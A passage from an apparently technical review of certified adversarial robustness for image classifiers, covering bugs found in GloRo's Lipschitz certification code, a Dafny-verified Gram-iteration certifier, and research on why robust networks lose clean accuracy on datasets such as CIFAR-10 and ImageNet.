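The first is a bug in the normalisation step of power iteration, which affects layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no defence. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. In a ReLU network this rescaling doesn't meaningfully change the Lipschitz constant, but GloRo's code returned a far smaller one. It reported that the network was correct and certified on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at radius 1.58.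 Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. (Brau and colleagues write that the attacks succeeded on a larger share than 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.)

The second bug was that the code certified a prediction at any radius when all its scores were equal. The margin is then zero, so the certified radius should be zero too. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. The third problem was that rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0 for networks with very small weights, which implies an unlimited radius.

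Even when implemented correctly, power iteration isn't a sound basis for certificates, because it can underestimate the spectral norm and so make the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small, which is safe. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM n times, then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. For diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, the estimate is 3.162 before any rounds, 3.009 after one and 3.0001 after two.

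Tobler and colleagues built a certifier on Gram iteration and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs. It calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They tested it on networks trained with GloRo's method:

| Dataset | Radius | Correct and certified | Difference from GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points lower |
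| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points lower |

The small differences suggest that the flaws barely affected results for normally trained networks. They are dangerous when a network or its inputs come from someone with a reason to deceive. Computing the bounds took 20 minutes for the Fashion-MNIST network and hours for the CIFAR-10 one, although each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

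The layers themselves can also contain errors. Boissin and colleagues tested published layers by computing their singular values and found that the original code for one activation function, Householder, lacked a factor of 1/√2. Each use could therefore enlarge a change in its input by a factor of √2, and ten uses could enlarge it by a factor of 32. Their own tests accept singular values that are off by up to 0.005 for some methods. If 20 layers each had a norm of 1.005, the product would be 1.10, and certificates that assume L = 1 would be 10% too large.

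LipNeXt's 16-bit training raises the same concern. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to about 0.4%, and Hu and colleagues do not report how far their trained matrices are from orthogonal. If rounding left each of 64 matrices with a norm of 1.002, the product of the norms would be 1.14. After training, an engineer can correct for this by computing an upper bound on each stored matrix's norm in higher precision and dividing every certified radius by the product of these bounds. The scores need similar care because rounding in the forward pass can make the margin between them look larger than it is.

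## Whether lost accuracy is the price of smoothness

Robust networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the gradient penalty lowered Swin-B's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and the largest LipNeXt scored 27.2 points below the ordinary Swin-B. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each possible cause calls for a different remedy. Smoothness may itself reduce accuracy, or the drop may come from the training loss, the data, the size of the network or the number of training images.

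*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attack changes the prediction. Under attacks of size 4/255, the ordinary Swin-B had 15.8% natural and 84.2% boundary error, while the penalised one had 22.2% and 26.2%. The penalty therefore cut boundary error by 58 percentage points and raised natural error by 6.4. The dispute is over whether that rise in natural error was unavoidable.

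### Dividing every score by a constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not reduce the accuracy it can reach. Dividing all the scores of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant L by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz. Each input's highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy and robustness are unchanged.

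For a plain ReLU network, the argument also covers layer-by-layer limits. Dividing the last layer by the product of all the layers' norms makes that product 1, and rescaling can then give every layer a norm of 1. Such limits exclude functions like |x| but no decision boundaries. For example, |x| − 1 can be replaced by |x|/2 − 1/2, which has the same sign everywhere.

Two experiments support the claim. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the constraint didn't stop it from fitting an arbitrary boundary. They also trained an ordinary network on MNIST and saw the spectral norm of its weights grow fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%, so the extra steepness didn't improve accuracy.

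But dividing the scores doesn't add robustness either, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as L. If L = 1,000 and the scores are divided by 1,000, a margin of 10 becomes 0.01, far below the 0.20 needed for a certificate at radius 36/255. The scaling argument doesn't establish that an accurate network can have a margin of 0.20 after this division.

The rescaled network also scores badly on the usual loss, cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss is 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and 0.688 at a margin of 0.01, close to the 0.693 that results from giving both classes equal probability. Training a 1-Lipschitz network on this loss therefore favours wide margins over correct predictions on difficult images. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default temperature. With a better temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

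In Béthune and colleagues' loss, the temperature multiplies the scores, whereas in the offset cross-entropy described earlier it divides them. As their temperature approaches zero, cross-entropy approaches an objective that rewards only the average certified radius, counted as negative for wrong predictions. They prove that this objective can produce a nearly useless classifier even when the classes don't overlap. Four points on a line show how:

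| Position | Class | Share of its class | Accurate score | Score x − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | − | 51% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | + | 49% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | − | 49% | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | + | 51% | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Both scores can come from 1-Lipschitz functions. The accurate function has an average signed radius of 0.5 in each class, for a total of 1.00. The other function has a total of 1.04, the highest possible, but it misclassifies the point at 2, which makes up 24.5% of the data if the classes are equally common. The objective causes this kind of drop in accuracy, and the engineer can reverse it by changing the loss function.

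### How far apart the classes are

A network can be both accurate and robust only if images of different classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for datasets including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Distance between the closest training images of different classes | Usual attack size | Distance divided by attack size |
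|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Images from different classes, including test images compared with training images, are more than twice the attack size apart, so an attack cannot turn two of them into the same image. The only exceptions are a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

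Yang and colleagues then prove that a suitable classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. An unperturbed image has distance 0 to its own class and at least 2r to every other. Each distance is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, so a perturbation shorter than r changes it by less than r, and the image's own class remains the closest. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255.

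This classifier needs the distance to every possible member of a class, including images nobody has photographed. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works for a new image only if a similar one is in the training set. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how slowly the distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. They estimate that reducing this ℓ2 distance to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

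Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin can learn from finitely many examples, however large the network, but this guarantee of generalisation is just as remote from practice. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For inputs with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.141, their lower bound on this dimension has more than 5,000 digits. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, so learning to classify them may take far fewer examples, but we can't work out how many from the theorem.

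### Data in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) constructs data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. In a small version, the strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of 100 weak features is the label times 0.3 plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

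A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of all 100 has mean 0.3 times the label and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.6 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign because 0.6 is less than 1, so a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

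No combination of the features avoids this conflict. An attacked example whose strong feature is right (probability 0.95) looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong (probability 0.05), so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 points of robust accuracy. Examples whose strong feature is wrong allow even less. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 99.87% it is at most about 2.6%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit, with 5% clean error and 19 × 5% = 95% robust accuracy.

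Yang and colleagues reply that the theorem needs an attack at least twice as large as the weak features' mean, and that its normally distributed noise makes the classes overlap, whereas real image classes are well separated. But samples from overlapping classes can show the same separation they measured in real images. In 50,000 examples from the small version above, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 2 apart, more than three times the attack size, which is about the same ratio as in SVHN. With 100 noisy features, random examples are far apart even where the classes overlap, so a finite sample can look separated when the distribution isn't.

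Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and smooth on ordinary photographs. Prach and Lampert point out that people label such images accurately and that small perturbations don't affect their answers.

Closely spaced or overlapping classes can also limit both clean and robust accuracy, but they don't always force a trade-off between the two. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 0.5. A threshold at zero gives the best clean accuracy, 97.7%, and also the best accuracy under perturbations of size 0.5, 84.1%.

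Accuracy and robustness conflict when a small group lies too close to a large one of another class. For example, 48% of the data might lie at −0.1 and 48% at +0.1, all in class B, with the remaining 4% at 0, in class A. Thresholds at ±0.05 give 100% clean accuracy, but an attack of size 0.06 can change every prediction. Always predicting B gives 96% accuracy with or without the attack. The robust classifier loses four points of clean accuracy that no amount of data or computation can recover.

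Yang and colleagues report that researchers have estimated the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, using optimal transport, a method of matching the examples of one class to those of another. On standard datasets with the usual attack sizes, the estimated error was zero. Estimates from finite datasets can miss an overlap between classes, for the same reason as the distance measurements, but they provide no evidence that the data alone explain the accuracy losses seen so far.

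### Whether the network is too small

A robust classifier may exist but need a larger network than the ones engineers train. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, makes this precise for networks that fit noisy labels. To fit n examples in d dimensions with p parameters, a network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

√(nd/p)

The law rests on these assumptions:

- The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, come from a distribution on which every Lipschitz function stays close to its average with high probability, as on a high-dimensional sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions.
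- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't predict.
- The network fits the training labels more closely than the noise level allows for a function that has learned only the true pattern.
- The parameters are bounded, and the outputs change in a controlled way when the parameters do.

A counting argument explains the formula. A single function with a small Lipschitz constant L hardly varies over random inputs, so the chance that it matches the noise at n of them is e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

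For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so with 10 million parameters the formula gives about 3.9, up to constants. Reducing this to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, whereas on the order of 50,000 can be enough to fit the labels if smoothness is ignored.

The value of 3.9 applies to inputs of length 1. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 once its mean colour is removed, so the value is about 0.28 on the ordinary pixel scale. If the labels are +1 and −1, a Lipschitz constant of 0.28 would still permit a certified radius of about 3.6, far more than 36/255. The hidden constant in the law would have to be about 25 to rule out certificates at 36/255. The bound would be lower still because CIFAR-10 labels are fairly clean and real images vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The law gives a good reason to expect larger networks to be smoother, but it doesn't explain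 why small certificates are so hard to obtain.

Consistent with this expectation, Khromov and Singh found that as they widened ordinary networks, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern called double descent.

On CIFAR-10, however, network size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without image augmentation and with a loss that required wide margins. An eight-layer fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Its test accuracy was much lower at every radius. They caution that a network able to fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small for the full variety of images.

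### Whether there are too few training images

Robust classification can need vastly more data than ordinary classification, even when the classes are far apart. Prach and Lampert prove this with an example in which every input has many large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right on clean data. An attack can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

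With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them, and a robust classifier can do no better than chance on the rest. Its expected accuracy under attack is therefore at most 50.6%. Each further large feature doubles the number of combinations. Unlike in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, a perfect robust classifier exists here, and examples with different labels are always at least 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

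CIFAR-10 has something like the tiny feature. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most variation to least. The components after the first 512 together hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% certified accuracy on the same data, no better than guessing among ten classes.

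Losing these faint directions can't fully explain the lost accuracy, though. An ordinary network trained on only the first 512 components reached 91% accuracy, compared with 94% on complete images. The robust network trained on those components had 89% certified accuracy on training images but 61% on test images, so most of the difficulty lay in generalising from the larger features.

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the total amount of training the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. Training longer on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

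This rate can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened. At 5 points per doubling, accuracy would rise from 62% with 50,000 images to about 83% with a million, but the best network they cite, trained with a million additional generated images, reached 78.1%. Their own 1-Lipschitz networks, kept at a fixed size, eventually stopped improving with more generated images, so additional data and larger networks work best together.

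Adversarial training shows similar diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report that Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and describe this as the current state of the art. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

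### Which explanation fits which loss

Training accuracy helps to separate these causes. If a network already does badly on its training images, the penalty, the network or the optimisation is at fault, and more images of the same kind won't help much. If it does well there but badly on test images, it isn't generalising. Yang and colleagues report both for CIFAR-10, using a ten-step attack of size 0.031:

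| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 10.3 points on the test set but hardly at all on the training images, so a lack of capacity can't explain the loss. Too little data or too little regularisation is more likely. The effect of adding dropout to TRADES supports this. In one setting on SVHN, it raised both clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy, from 54.4% to 62.4%.

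The gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 13.1 points on test images and 5.1 points on training images. The network's robust accuracy was low on both, so it hadn't learned to resist attacks even on images it had seen. On Restricted ImageNet, the penalty lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on training images and 5.0 on test images, which looks like underfitting. Yang and colleagues didn't tune any method for its best performance, so a better penalty strength or a smoother activation function might have recovered some of this accuracy.

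For 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, the choice of loss accounts for much of the difference in clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% and 61.7%. The architecture can generalise well on clean images, but none of the settings they tried gave good results on both measures. With 50,000 training images, the 16.4-point drop in clean accuracy came from training for useful margins, not from the Lipschitz limit itself.

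Network size is a more plausible cause on ImageNet, where widening LipNeXt kept raising certified accuracy. Conflict within the data is the hardest cause to establish. It would produce a loss of accuracy that no amount of extra data and capacity could remove, and on CIFAR-10 adding either still helps.
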